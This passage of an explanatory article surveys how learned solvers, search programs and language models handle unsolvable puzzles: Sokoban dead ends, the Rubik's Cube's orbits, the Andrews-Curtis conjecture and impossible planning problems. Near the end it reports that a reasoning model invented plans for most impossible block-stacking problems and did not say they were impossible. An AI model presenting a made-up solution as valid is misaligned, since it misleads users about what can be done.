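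The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences if a search uses the detector to discard positions. A missed dead end wastes time, but a false alarm can remove the only route to the goal, and the search would then report a solvable level as unsolvable. If a detector wrongly rejects 1% of solvable positions and its errors are independent, a particular 30-move solution survives with a probability of 0.99^30, or about 74%, so high accuracy on individual positions is not enough. It is safer to use the detector to lower a position's priority in the queue without removing it.

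### Several moves without looking

An agent that makes several moves before it looks at the board again is more likely to run into a dead end. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies such an agent on a sliding puzzle, where it can undo every mistake, and on Sokoban, where some mistakes are permanent. The agent is a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, with seven billion parameters. At each decision it produces a sequence of eight moves and chooses how many of them to make (1, 2, 4 or 8) before it sees the board again. It is limited to a fixed number of decisions, and every test puzzle is solvable at the start.

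The agent first learned from an exact solver's shortest solutions, which contain no dead ends, and then by trial and error, which can lead to them. The table compares the trained agent with versions in which Li and colleagues fixed the number of moves per decision or drew it at random.

| | Sliding puzzle | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions allowed | 15 | 6 |
| Solved, best fixed number of moves | 45.3% (3 moves) | 32.8% (8 moves) |
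| Solved, random number of moves | 35.9% | 15.6% |
| Solved, agent chooses the number | 60.9% | 35.9% |
| Decisions in which the agent chose 8 moves | 10.9% | 62.1% |

In Sokoban, the agent chose the longest sequence in most decisions, even though a mistake can be final and looking at the board more often could help avoid one. The tight budget is a likely reason, since an agent that looked after every move could make only six moves before its decisions ran out. The two puzzles differ in budget and difficulty as well as in reversibility, so the table can't isolate the effect of dead ends.

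The gain on Sokoban is also small. All the success rates for the two puzzles are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test puzzles of each kind. If so, choosing the number of moves raised the Sokoban levels solved from 21 to 23 and the sliding puzzles solved from 29 to 39. After the first stage of training, the agent already solved 34.4% of the Sokoban levels, or 22 of 64, with the best fixed number of moves. The trial-and-error stage, in which the agent could meet dead ends, therefore added almost nothing on Sokoban.

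Many failed runs on the sliding puzzle ended farther from the goal than they began, but the puzzle could still be solved. In Sokoban, Li and colleagues found that a single miscounted push often locked a box permanently, though they don't say in how many of the failed levels this happened. In their example, the level was ten moves from solved and the agent was making four moves per decision. It should have moved left twice and then up, but it moved left three times. The third move pushed a box into a corner, and the move up ran into a wall. The agent saw the result only after all four moves, and it spent its remaining five decisions on a level that could no longer be solved.

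## What the network's internal representations reveal

Circling and running out of time are weak evidence that a puzzle is unsolvable, because learned solvers do both on solvable puzzles too. The network's internal representations might be better evidence. Each layer of a neural network turns a position into a list of numbers, called activations, which is the network's representation of that position. If a solver's representations of valid and twisted cubes differed in some regular way, an observer could tell the cubes apart without watching any moves.

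Nobody seems to have looked for a difference between how networks represent solvable and unsolvable puzzles internally. There is good evidence on two related questions, though: which features of a puzzle networks represent, and how well they learn parity.

### How a network learned the maze instead of the game

In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn representations good enough to replace search. They started with contrastive training, the method Liu and colleagues used for their agents. It trains the network to represent states from the same game as closer together than states from different games, so the distance between two representations should reflect how many moves separate the states.

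On Sokoban, the network learned to compare walls. Each game had its own wall layout, and the walls never move, so two states with the same walls almost certainly came from the same game. The network reached near-perfect accuracy on its training task almost immediately, but the distances between its representations were a poor measure of the number of moves between states. When Ziarko and colleagues plotted the representations in two dimensions, each game formed its own tight cluster. The same thing happened with Digit Jumper, a puzzle in which the number on each square sets the length of the next jump and the board never changes during a game.

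They call a feature that stays constant throughout a game its context. To remove it, they compare states from the same game with each other. The walls are then no help, and the network has to use what changes over time. In the idealized version of the method, every comparison is between states with the same context C, and training maximizes a lower bound on

I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C).

Ordinary contrastive training maximizes I(X; X₊), the information that a state X gives about a later state X₊ of the same game. The second term is the information that X₊ gives about the context, so training now penalizes the network for keeping that information. The derivation assumes that each state reveals the context by itself, which is true in Sokoban because the walls are visible in every position.

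The practical version, called CRTR, doesn't need the context to be specified. It draws two pairs of states from each game instead of one, so some comparisons are between states of the same game. This improved results on every puzzle in the study, while comparing states only within games made results worse.

A few turns of a Rubik's Cube leave many stickers in place. Ziarko and colleagues found that on well-scrambled cubes, counting the stickers that differ between two states shows with 90% accuracy whether they come from the same trajectory. A network can therefore do well in training without learning much about how many moves separate two states, though their training method, CRTR, makes this harder.

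### Solving puzzles without search

The representations were tested using greedy play, which rates a state by how close its representation is to the goal's. The test covered 1,000 instances of each of five puzzles, with up to 6,000 moves per instance. Greedy play solved nearly all instances of four puzzles (the cube, the 15-puzzle, Lights Out and Digit Jumper), including every test cube. The table gives the average number of moves on two of these four puzzles. The supervised network learned to predict the number of moves between two states directly.

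| | CRTR | Ordinary contrastive training | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | 448.7 | 1,830.3 | solved none |
| 15-puzzle | 82.4 | 119.5 | 1,054.3 |

The cube solutions are very long compared with a beginner's method, which needs only about 100 moves. Partway through them, blocks of matching pieces appear and grow, much as they do when people solve a cube, although nobody programmed or rewarded this. A best-first search with the same representations found solutions of about 57 moves, but it solved only 63% of the cubes within its limit of 6,000 generated positions.

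These results also suggest that the step limit may explain some of the Chervov network's greedy failures. Morozov and colleagues stopped every run after 100 steps, and at least half of the CRTR solutions would not have fit within that limit.

A player without a memory would loop forever on a twisted cube, as shown in the second section. The CRTR search programs skip positions they have already processed. If the greedy player does too, it would keep reaching new positions in the twisted cube's orbit until it hit the 6,000-move limit. Since it solved all 1,000 solvable test cubes within that limit, a failure would be fairly strong evidence that something was wrong with the cube. Nobody seems to have tested it on a twisted cube.

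Sokoban was the exception, with greedy play solving few levels, which Ziarko and colleagues put down to dead ends. When they added a search, which can back out of a dead end and lose only time, Sokoban was one of the two puzzles on which CRTR gained most over ordinary contrastive training. The distance measure may be part of the problem. For Sokoban they used the squared straight-line distance between representations, which is the same in both directions, so it can't capture the fact that one push can put a box in a corner but no push can get it out.

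### Why the same change could hide an unsolvable position

No experiment has tested what follows. It is an inference from how CRTR works.

An invariant, such as a cube's total corner twist, fits the definition of a context exactly. If a network were trained on cubes from all twelve orbits in equal numbers, ordinary contrastive training would compare each state with states from other games, and eleven of every twelve of those would be in a different orbit. A network that could compute the orbit could rule them all out, so training would favor representing the feature that separates solvable cubes from unsolvable ones. Comparing states only within the same game makes the representation better for choosing moves, but the orbit would then be useless for the comparison, and training would remove the information that shows the goal is out of reach.

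CRTR itself would probably remove information about the orbit less thoroughly. Its batches contain 512 pairs of states, two from each game, so only one of the 511 comparisons for each state is with a state from the same game. Information about the orbit would still help with most of the others. On Sokoban this small share was enough to break up the clusters, but it is hard to guess whether it would be enough for a cube's orbit.

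The argument also requires training data that includes several orbits. The data covered only one, so neither training method favored representing the total twist or removing it. The network must also be able to compute the invariant, which is harder than recognizing walls.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Like the corner twist, the parity of a cube's flipped edges can't be detected from only some of the pieces. Training adjusts a network in small steps toward features that already help a little, but features that use only some of the inputs don't help at all with parity.

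*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with a single hidden layer can represent the parity of a string of bits, but standard training fails to find it once the string is moderately long. In *QuasiNet*, Malinovská, Holenda and Malinovský (2024) trained 100 small ordinary networks at each length for up to 10,000 passes through the data. All 100 learned the parity of three bits, 91 learned it for four, 44 for five and 33 for seven. Their own design multiplies the hidden values instead of adding them, and all 100 of its networks succeeded at each of these lengths. If bits are written as +1 and −1, their product is the parity, so this design has the right operation built in. The ordinary networks had at most 50 hidden units, far fewer than a cube solver, so the counts suggest that parity gets harder to learn as strings get longer but don't show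 where larger networks would fail.

The parity of a permutation takes more work to compute, because the network first has to compare pairs of items. Parity is odd or even depending on whether the number of inversions, or pairs in the wrong order, is odd or even. Kvinge (2026), in *PermuFormer*, trained a language-model-style network with 75 million parameters on 39.8 million examples of 306 tasks on permutations of 2 to 11 items. Early versions had trouble with parity but did better on some elaborate tasks with long answers. Kvinge then trained the network to write out intermediate results before answering, which substantially improved its performance on parity and similar tasks.

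Kvinge trained linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activations, to see when an answer becomes available inside the network. The probes could read the number of inversions before the network had written anything, but they could read the parity only once it was writing its intermediate results, even though the parity is just whether that number is odd. A likely reason is that an estimate of the number can be off by one and still be very good, while the same error makes the parity wrong. Kvinge cautions that the parity might be present earlier in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

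He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small networks to give only the sign (the parity) of a product of permutations of five items, with no intermediate steps. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 50%, no better than chance, and a linear probe for the sign scored between 47% and 53%. The paper treats one pass through such a network as a fixed-depth circuit that can count. Counting the odd permutations is enough to find the sign, so the obstacle here seems to be training rather than what the network could represent.

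Some networks do learn to use parity. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes language models trained on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five items. Some showed signs of an algorithm that relies on parity, and others showed signs of a different one. In training, these models had to give the full arrangement after every step, an important difference from the study by He and colleagues, where the models gave only a single bit at the end.

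A network that estimates a cube's distance from the goal would gain a little accuracy by computing the parity of the corner permutation, because a solvable cube is an even number of moves from the goal exactly when that permutation is even. It would gain nothing by comparing this parity with the parity of the edges, because the two always match in training. Adding up the corner twists would not help either.

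### Distances that can be infinite

Distances could express unreachability directly if they could be infinite. The mathematical object that allows for this is a quasimetric, which gives every ordered pair of states a distance d and satisfies

d(x, x) = 0 and d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

*Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (Wang and Isola, 2022) defines a quasimetric as a distance that can be infinite and need not be the same in both directions. In Sokoban, the distance from a solvable position to a dead end can then be 1 while the distance back is infinite. On the cube, distances are the same in both directions, and the distance between positions in different orbits is infinite.

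Wang and Isola tested several kinds of network on a map of links between 685,230 web pages, some of which can't be reached from others. The networks learned 0.9^d instead of the distance d, so an unreachable page has a target of 0, which a network can approach by predicting a large distance.

| Type of network | Average error for reachable pages | Average predicted distance for unreachable pages |
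|---|---|---|
| Wang and Isola's quasimetric | 1.3 | 118 |
| Best ordinary distance, same in both directions | 7.5 | 54 |
| Best network without any constraint | 2.1 | 60 |

The quasimetric best separated reachable from unreachable pages, but the unconstrained network also predicted a distance of about 60 for unreachable pages, and its error on reachable ones was only about two links. Having training targets for unreachable pages may therefore matter more than the type of distance. A solver that trains only on cubes from one orbit has no targets for unreachable states.

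In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) learn distances between states without needing targets for distant pairs. Their method keeps the distance across each move no greater than that move's cost, and otherwise pushes all pairs of states as far apart as it can. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut, when the distance between the objects equals that chain's length. They prove that the method recovers the correct distances when moves have no random effects and the data cover enough of the states.

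No chain of moves connects two orbits, so nothing should limit how far apart their positions are pulled. In the small sliding puzzle, the positions form two separate rings of twelve. Within a ring, no distance can exceed 6, but we can set the distances for all 288 ordered pairs with one position in each ring to 10, or to a million, without breaking any rule. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) writes the same problem as a linear program that maximizes the sum of all distances under these rules, and for the two rings that sum has no maximum.

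During training, distances within an orbit should settle while distances between orbits keep growing. That growth would indicate that the graph is disconnected. It might be slow, because Wang, Torralba and colleagues give less weight to distances that are already large. The training data would also have to pair some starting positions with goals in other orbits. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) repeats that the guarantee depends on covering enough moves and enough pairs of states and goals.

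The network would still have to compute the invariant to give similar-looking cubes from different orbits very different representations. But quasimetric learning would reward it for doing so, whereas comparing states only within games would penalize it. Nobody seems to have tried quasimetric learning on a puzzle with several orbits.

### Counting orbits with the graph Laplacian

The Laplacian is a matrix with a row and a column for every state. It has the state's number of neighbors on the diagonal, −1 wherever a move links two states, and 0 elsewhere. If f assigns a number to every state and L is the Laplacian, then

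f · Lf = the sum over all links (u, v) of [ f(u) − f(v) ]².

This sum is zero only if f has the same value at both ends of every link. Such a function is constant on each orbit, which makes it an invariant. There is one independent function of this kind for every orbit, so the Laplacian has as many zero eigenvalues as there are orbits.

On a ring of twelve positions, the eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(30° × k) for k from 0 to 11. Combining the small puzzle's two rings in one matrix doubles the number of times each value occurs.

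| Eigenvalue | One ring | Both rings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.27 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.73 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

One eigenfunction of the Laplacian for eigenvalue 0 is 1 everywhere. Another is +1 on the solvable ring and −1 on the unsolvable one, so its sign gives the cyclic order of the tiles. Joining the two rings with a single link would raise the second zero eigenvalue to about 0.05. The 15-puzzle's state graph also has two connected parts, as *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) notes, so its Laplacian has two zero eigenvalues. The Laplacian for all the ways of assembling a Rubik's Cube has twelve.

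A matrix with 519 quintillion rows is too large to work with directly, but a network can approximate the eigenfunctions with the smallest eigenvalues. Steccanella and colleagues describe a family of methods that learn such representations from random walks. In the simplest version, the network outputs one number per state and is trained to change that number as little as possible with each move. To rule out a constant output, the numbers must average 0 and have a variance of 1. On one ring of twelve, the average squared change per move can't fall below 0.27. On two separate rings it can reach 0, and when it does, the network's output is the invariant.

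For the cube, one could generate the training positions by simulating randomly reassembled cubes and then apply legal moves to each. This requires no knowledge of the invariants. If the average change fell to zero, the network would have found an invariant that nobody had supplied. A change that stayed above zero would prove little, since a network that can't learn parity would produce the same result on a disconnected graph. A value slightly above zero could also mean that the graph is connected but has a bottleneck, like the two rings with one link between them.

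The method suits the cube because every move is reversible. Steccanella and colleagues point out that these representations usually ignore the direction of moves, so they suit irreversible moves poorly. On a Sokoban level, ignoring direction would put each dead end in the same connected part as the solvable position it came from.

### The missing experiment: a probe for the three invariants

A more direct test would check whether the trained solver's activations already contain the invariants, without changing the solver. The network of Douglas and Fraser-Taliente would suit this test because its searches are known to get worse when a corner is twisted. One would simulate many cubes assembled at random, which spreads them evenly over the twelve orbits, and record the network's activations at every layer for each cube. Three probes would then predict the three invariants from these activations.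 Guessing would be right a third of the time for the corner twist and half the time for the other two. The probes have to train on unsolvable cubes as well, because the invariants are the same for all solvable cubes.

The main risk is that the probe computes the invariant itself. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) represents the cube compactly as a table with a row for each of the 20 movable pieces and 24 columns for the places and orientations a piece can have. A weighted sum of the entries gives the total of the eight corner twists, a number from 0 to 16. The invariant is the remainder when this total is divided by 3, which is not a weighted sum, so a linear probe on the raw table could do little better than guess. A more flexible probe might learn to compute the remainder from the table alone.

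One would therefore train the same probe on the raw input and on the activations of an identical network with random weights. Only a score above both would show that training had put the invariant into the representation. A third control would train a network of the same design to sort cubes into the twelve orbits. If that network learned the task but the probe still could not detect the invariant in its activations, the problem would be with the probe.

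It would also help to probe separately for corner parity and edge parity. These are the most likely to turn up, since a solver has a small incentive to compute at least one of them. If the network represents both, a cube with two swapped edges should produce activations in which the two parities disagree, which no solvable cube can do. The total twist should be the hardest to find. If a linear probe fails everywhere, Kvinge's caution applies, because the information could be present in a form the probe cannot read.

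A successful probe would show that the information is present, but not that the solver uses it. Testing for use would require changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the chosen moves change, as Bush and colleagues did with the plans represented in a Sokoban network.

All three probes need someone who knows the invariants to label the cubes. A variant could avoid this by labeling each cube only as scrambled from the solved state or assembled at random. One in twelve of the assembled cubes would be solvable by chance and indistinguishable from the scrambled ones, so with equal numbers of both kinds, no probe could be right more than 95.8% of the time. A score well above 50%, and above the controls, would show that legal moves cannot reach some of the cubes. The variant needs a way to produce positions without legal moves, which on a cube means taking it apart.

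## Searches where nobody knows whether a path exists

The probes proposed in the last section need cubes whose solvability is known, and a little arithmetic is enough to determine it. For some puzzles, nobody has found a test like this. When a search fails on one of them, there may be no path, or the path may be longer than the search could follow. The best-studied example is the Andrews-Curtis conjecture, an open problem in algebra from 1965. Mathematicians have tried ordinary search programs, learned agents and automated theorem provers on it.

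### Two words and three moves

A position in this puzzle is a pair of words made of the letters x and y and their inverses, written X and Y. A letter next to its inverse cancels, so xXy is the same as y. Each word stands for the equation that sets it equal to 1. A pair counts as a position only if its two equations force both x and y to equal 1, which means that the pair describes the trivial group, the group with only one element.

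A player has three kinds of move. The first replaces a word with its inverse by reversing the order of the letters and swapping each letter for its inverse. The second adds one word to the end of the other. The third puts any letter in front of a word and that letter's inverse at the end. The goal is to reach the pair (x, y).

The pair (xxy, xy) can be solved in four moves. Inverting the second word gives YX. Appending this to the first word gives xxyYX, which cancels to x. Appending x to YX leaves Y, and inverting that gives y.

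Andrews and Curtis conjectured that every position can be solved. The full conjecture allows any number of letters, with as many words as letters. Every move can be undone, so positions form orbits, as they do on the cube. Gilman and Myasnikov (2025), in *Andrews-Curtis groups*, treat the moves as a group acting on the positions. The conjecture is then that there is only one orbit, meaning that the state graph is connected. A counterexample would be a position that no sequence of moves can solve, like a cube with a twisted corner.

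A weaker version, the stable conjecture, also lets the player add a new letter together with a word that consists of only that letter, and remove such a pair later. The extra moves might make some otherwise unsolvable positions solvable.

### The shortest open case

In 1985 Akbulut and Kirby introduced a family of positions that might be counterexamples. One of them, AK(3), has the equations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy. Written as words, these are xxxYYYY and xyxYXY, which have 13 letters in total.

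A short proof shows that these equations force x = y = 1. Let D = xyx. The second equation gives Dx = yD and Dy = xD, so moving D past a letter swaps x and y. Applying this swap to x³ = y⁴ gives y³ = x⁴. Since x⁴ = x·x³ = xy⁴, we get xy⁴ = y³, so x = Y. The equation xyx = yxy then reduces to x = y, and x³ = y⁴ becomes x³ = x⁴, so x = 1.

This proof does not solve the puzzle, because it keeps the old equations alongside the new ones, while a player has only two words and overwrites one of them with each move.

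AK(3) is the shortest possible counterexample with two distinct letters. Miasnikov showed that every position with up to 12 letters in total can be solved, and Havas and Ramsay showed that every position with 13 can either be solved or connected to AK(3) (recounted in Fagan and McCammond, 2026, *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples*).

An exhaustive search can prove that a small sliding puzzle has no solution, but it can't do so here because words can grow without limit and the search never runs out of new positions. Researchers therefore cap the length of the words. One such search found no solution of AK(3) in which each word stays within 20 letters, which shows only that any solution must include a longer word.

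Solutions can also be extremely long. Lackenby (2026), in *The stable Andrews-Curtis conjecture and thickenable presentations of the trivial group*, states a theorem of Bridson for puzzles with four or more letters. For infinitely many values of ℓ there is a solvable position with at most 24(ℓ + 1) letters whose shortest solution needs at least

2^(2^(2^…)) moves, a tower of log₂(ℓ) twos.

At ℓ = 32 this bound is 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The theorem does not cover AK(3), which has only two letters. But it shows that some solvable positions of this type are beyond the reach of any search that makes its moves one at a time, so we can't conclude much from the failures on AK(3).

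### What the learned agent solved

In *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024) tested search programs and a learned agent on 1,190 positions from another family of suspected counterexamples, introduced by Miller and Schupp. Each position consists of the equations X yⁿ x = yⁿ⁺¹ and x = w, where n is a whole number from 1 to 7 and w is a word of at most seven letters with equal numbers of x and X.

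A search that explores positions in order of their distance from the start solved 278 of them. A second search, which always extends the shortest position found so far, solved 533. Each could visit up to a million positions. Shehper and colleagues call the second one greedy search, but unlike greedy play, it keeps a queue and can go back to alternatives. It involves no learning.

The agent was a pair of small neural networks. It lost up to 10 points per move, depending on how long the words were, and won 1,000 points for reaching the goal. It solved 431 positions with runs limited to 200 moves, and 402 with runs limited to 400. Greedy search had solved all of these positions, but the agent found shorter solutions for many of them.

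An agent can't solve a position that needs more moves than the limit allows, which explains some of the failures. Raising the limit to 2,000 made training so slow that the agent had solved only 219 positions when training ended. Shehper and colleagues then raised the limit gradually from 200 to 1,200, and this agent solved two positions that greedy search had missed. Its solutions were 195 and 381 moves long after the researchers removed sequences of moves that did nothing.

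Chance also affected the results. Five agents that differed only in their random seed solved between 323 and 354 positions. Of the harder positions, those solved after 80 million training moves but not after 40 million, 36 were solved by at least one agent but only 5 by all five. When one agent fails on one of these positions, the cause is often its particular training run.

Greedy search solved every n = 1 position it was given, which led Shehper and colleagues to prove that the whole infinite family with n = 1 can be solved, whatever w is.

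### A sign of difficulty, not of impossibility

Shehper and colleagues also looked for a difference between the positions greedy search had solved and the rest. They trained a language model on about 1.8 million positions, made by applying random moves to the original 1,190. The training data did not indicate which positions had been solved, but the model's representations of solved and unsolved positions still tended to form separate clusters. Shehper and colleagues suggest that an invariant probably distinguishes the two groups.

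Later results rule this out if "invariant" has its usual meaning. At least 107 of the 657 unsolved positions turned out to be solvable, so they are in the same orbit as the solved ones and have the same value for every invariant. The clusters must reflect something else, possibly that the unsolved positions tend to have larger n and therefore more y's, a difference that persisted after thousands of random moves.

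A classifier that predicted which positions the agent would solve has the same limitation. Using features of the positions within five moves of a given position, it reached an F1 score of 0.962, compared with 0.885 using only the position's length. Its labels came from an agent that solved 417 positions and failed on 773. At least 223 of those 773 can be solved, so the classifier learned to recognize which positions were hard for this agent.

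### A reduction that rested on a misprint

In August 2024 Shehper and colleagues also announced that AK(3) could be solved with the extra moves of the stable conjecture. Their search found a path of 53 moves between AK(3) and a position with 25 letters. Myasnikov, Myasnikov and Shpilrain had written in 2002 that stable moves could solve this second position, so the same kind of moves could solve AK(3) too.

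Lisitsa (2025), in *Stable Andrews-Curtis trivialization of AK(3) revisited*, used Prover9, a general-purpose theorem prover, to find other paths between the same two positions. Lisitsa wrote R(x, y) for "the pair (x, y) can be reached" and gave Prover9 each move as a rule, such as "if R(x, y), then R(x, yx)". Prover9 then had to derive R for AK(3) from R for the 25-letter position. It found a proof in 71 minutes on an ordinary computer, and the proof contained a path of 252 moves. A second run, with the same set of moves as Shehper and colleagues, took about 15 minutes and gave a path of 110 moves.

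A month later Shehper and colleagues withdrew the conclusion. The 2002 article derived its position from a drawing of a tangled loop that can be untangled, using one equation for each of the drawing's 14 crossings. Stable moves can solve any position derived this way from such a drawing. But the 13th equation contained a misprint, x₅ in place of x₄, and the resulting equations match no drawing. Deleting any one equation from a correct set leaves the group unchanged, but with the misprint, the group depends on which equation is deleted.

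The paths are still correct and prove that AK(3) and the 25-letter position are in the same orbit. But nobody now knows whether stable moves can solve either one. Lisitsa's paths could not have exposed the error, because both studies relied on the same published claim about the 25-letter position.

### Easy, impossible, and little in between

*The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, revisits the 1,190 positions with a better set of moves. A substitution inserts one word into the other where at least one pair of letters cancels, and replaces several ordinary moves. The table shows how many positions greedy search solved.

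| Moves used | Positions visited, at most | Solved out of 1,190 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 533 |
| Substitutions | 614 | 533 |
| Substitutions | 10,000 | 604 |
| Substitutions | 100,000 | 634 |
| Substitutions | 1,000,000 | 640 |
| Substitutions | 10,000,000 | 640 |

Better moves made the search about 1,600 times more efficient, but the last tenfold increase in the search budget solved no more positions. Most positions were either easy or out of reach of every method. Fagan and colleagues found the same pattern in their list of 213,946 positions with up to 19 letters. Greedy search solved 125,192 of them, visiting at most 51 positions for half of those, and failed on the other 88,754 after visiting ten million positions for each.

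The 550 positions left from the original set could be unsolvable, or their solutions could be so long that ten million positions is still far too few. We would expect this table in either case.

The gap also makes training difficult. A cube solver can learn from scrambles of the solved cube, because long scrambles reach typical positions. Here, greedy search easily shortens scrambles of (x, y), and it shortens scrambles of AK(3) back to AK(3). Fagan and colleagues got around this by rewriting both words of a solved position with a rule such as "replace every x with xy". The solution carries over, but it may have to pass through longer words, which greedy search avoids. They trained a second network to choose the rules that made positions hardest for greedy search, and built a collection of 1,136,154 hard positions that are certain to be solvable.

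Their new agent uses substitutions and a network designed for words whose ends join in a ring. It solved 610 positions in its best run, compared with 457 for the earlier design, and its solutions were often much shorter than those of greedy search. It never solved a position outside the 640. The best results came from training on those 640 and the new collections, without the 550 unsolved positions, so this agent trained only on solvable positions, as the cube solvers did.

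### Paths as certificates

A path between two unsolved positions shows that either both can be solved or neither can. Fagan and colleagues used such connections to group the 550 unsolved positions into 261 classes, but did not publish the paths. Carreras (2026), in *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier*, could not reproduce the grouping from three simple symmetry rules and suspects that it records connections Fagan and colleagues found during their searches.

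The greedy search of Shehper and colleagues failed to solve six 14-letter positions. They stated that four of these were connected to AK(3), but did not give the moves. Carreras, who worked with AI systems, published paths for all six. Paths of 22 and 101 moves connect two of those four to AK(3), and paths of 58 and 155 moves connect the other four of the six in pairs. AK(3) and the six positions therefore lie in at most three orbits. A short program replays each path in less than a second, so anyone can check the paths without trusting the search that found them.

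In the same article, Carreras reports a failed search for paths made of substitutions from two of the other positions to AK(3). The search examined 13.5 million positions and ruled out every such path on which the two words never have more than 26 letters in total. Another of the six positions connects to AK(3) by a path on which the total never exceeds 19. Carreras writes that the failed search is not evidence that the positions are in different orbits, because a path might need longer words or moves that aren't substitutions.

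*AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery for the Andrews–Curtis Conjecture* provides a similar check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. It also reports that language models that do well on competition problems failed on tasks related to the conjecture.

### Where the conjecture stands

Nobody had settled the conjecture or AK(3) by late November 2026. In an article dated 25 November, Fagan and McCammond describe the conjecture as "wide open, likely to be false" and list AK(3) as undecided in the stable version as well. AI systems had solved a number of famous open problems by then, but none seems to have found a solution of AK(3) or a proof that it has none.

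Their own result concerns a geometric form of the stable conjecture, which represents positions as surfaces whose sheets meet along lines and at special corner points. They build a surface with seven corner points for AK(3). Earlier computations had shown that every surface of the relevant kind with six or fewer corner points can be reduced to a point, so AK(3) is the simplest open case by this measure too.

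### What a proof of unsolvability would need

A list of moves would prove that AK(3) can be solved, and a program like Carreras's could check the list immediately. No finite search can prove that AK(3) can't be solved, because the orbit is infinite. That proof would require an invariant that differs between AK(3) and (x, y), or some other argument that covers all paths at once.

The obvious invariant does not work. Count each letter in each word, with inverses as −1. For AK(3), the first word has 3 x's and −4 y's, and the second has 1 and −1. Arrange the counts in a two-by-two table and take its determinant:

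3 × (−1) − (−4) × 1 = 1.

Appending one word to the other adds one row of the table to the other, which leaves the determinant unchanged. Inverting a word only flips the determinant's sign, and putting a letter in front and its inverse at the end changes no counts. The determinant's absolute value is therefore an invariant. But it equals 1 for every pair that describes the trivial group, including the goal, so it can't distinguish any two of these positions.

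A more promising idea was to replace x and y with elements of a finite group, but no such calculation can produce a counterexample. The replacement turns each position into a pair of elements, and a computer can work out all the orbits of these pairs. If AK(3) and the goal were in different orbits for even one finite group, AK(3) would be unsolvable. Borovik, Lubotzky and Myasnikov proved in 2005 that this never happens.

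Theory has done more to show that positions can be solved. Any position defines a two-dimensional shape, and Lackenby calls the position thickenable if that shape fits inside a suitable kind of three-dimensional space. An algorithm can check this, and every thickenable position is solvable. Lackenby also proves that a thickenable position with ℓ letters can be solved in at most 2^(2^(cℓ²)) stable moves, where c is a constant. This bound is huge, but far smaller than Bridson's towers when ℓ is large. A position that fails the test may still be solvable. Lackenby still lists AK(3) among the potential counterexamples.

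### A graph that theory connected

The Markoff graphs show how a question of this kind can be settled without finding the paths. For a prime number p, the positions are the triples of remainders modulo p, other than (0, 0, 0), that satisfy

x² + y² + z² = 3xyz.

A move replaces one of the three numbers, for example x with 3yz − x, or changes their order. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the first kind of move leads to (2, 1, 1), then to (2, 5, 1), and so on. The conjecture is that moves connect all the triples for every prime. Each prime has only finitely many triples, so a computer can check one prime at a time, and de Courcy-Ireland and Lee did this for all primes up to 3,000. Such checks can't prove the conjecture, because there are infinitely many primes.

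Two theorems together show that the graph is connected for all but finitely many primes p. Bourgain, Gamburd and Sarnak proved that one component contains almost every triple, and that the number left over is smaller than any fixed power of p, such as the square root of p, once p is large enough. Chen then proved that the number of triples in every component is a multiple of p. A second component would therefore have at least p triples, which is more than the first theorem allows for large p. In 2023 Eddy, Fuchs and colleagues calculated that this argument covers every prime above about 3.4 × 10³⁹², which left the primes between 3,000 and that number open.

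## Tests of language models on puzzles with no solution

Unlike a cube solver, a language model can answer that a puzzle has no solution. Early models almost never did. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave block-stacking problems to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before it answers. It solved 97.8% of 600 solvable problems. They then made 100 of the problems impossible by adding a requirement, such as one block sitting directly on two others. The prompt included the formal rules, so "A is on B" could not mean "A is somewhere above B".

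In a disguised version of the same puzzle, random strings replaced the familiar words.

| o1-preview's answer | Ordinary wording | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible problem, recognized as impossible | 27% | 16% |
| Impossible problem, empty plan with no explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Impossible problem, invented plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable problem, wrongly called impossible | 0% | 11.5% |

With ordinary wording, the model was right whenever it called a problem impossible. In the disguised version, it called solvable problems impossible almost as often as it did impossible ones. If half the problems had been impossible, only about 58% of its claims of impossibility would have been right.

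### River crossings that nobody could make

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on a puzzle in which several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river by boat. An actor may not be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. In the larger versions, the boat held three people, however many pairs there were. No model solved any version with more than five pairs, and the paper scored these as failures. A month later, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

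Six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. If six pairs start on the left bank, the first trip that takes agents across carries at most three of them, so at least three pairs stay on the left. To keep the pairs complete, the boat must return with either exactly one pair or every agent who has crossed, which undoes the progress. If one pair returns, at least four pairs are on the left. The next trip can take one pair, which leaves at least three again, but it cannot take all the remaining agents because there are at least four of them. The crossing therefore never gets any further. With five pairs, two can stay on the left after the first crossing of agents and three after the return, and three agents fit in the boat.

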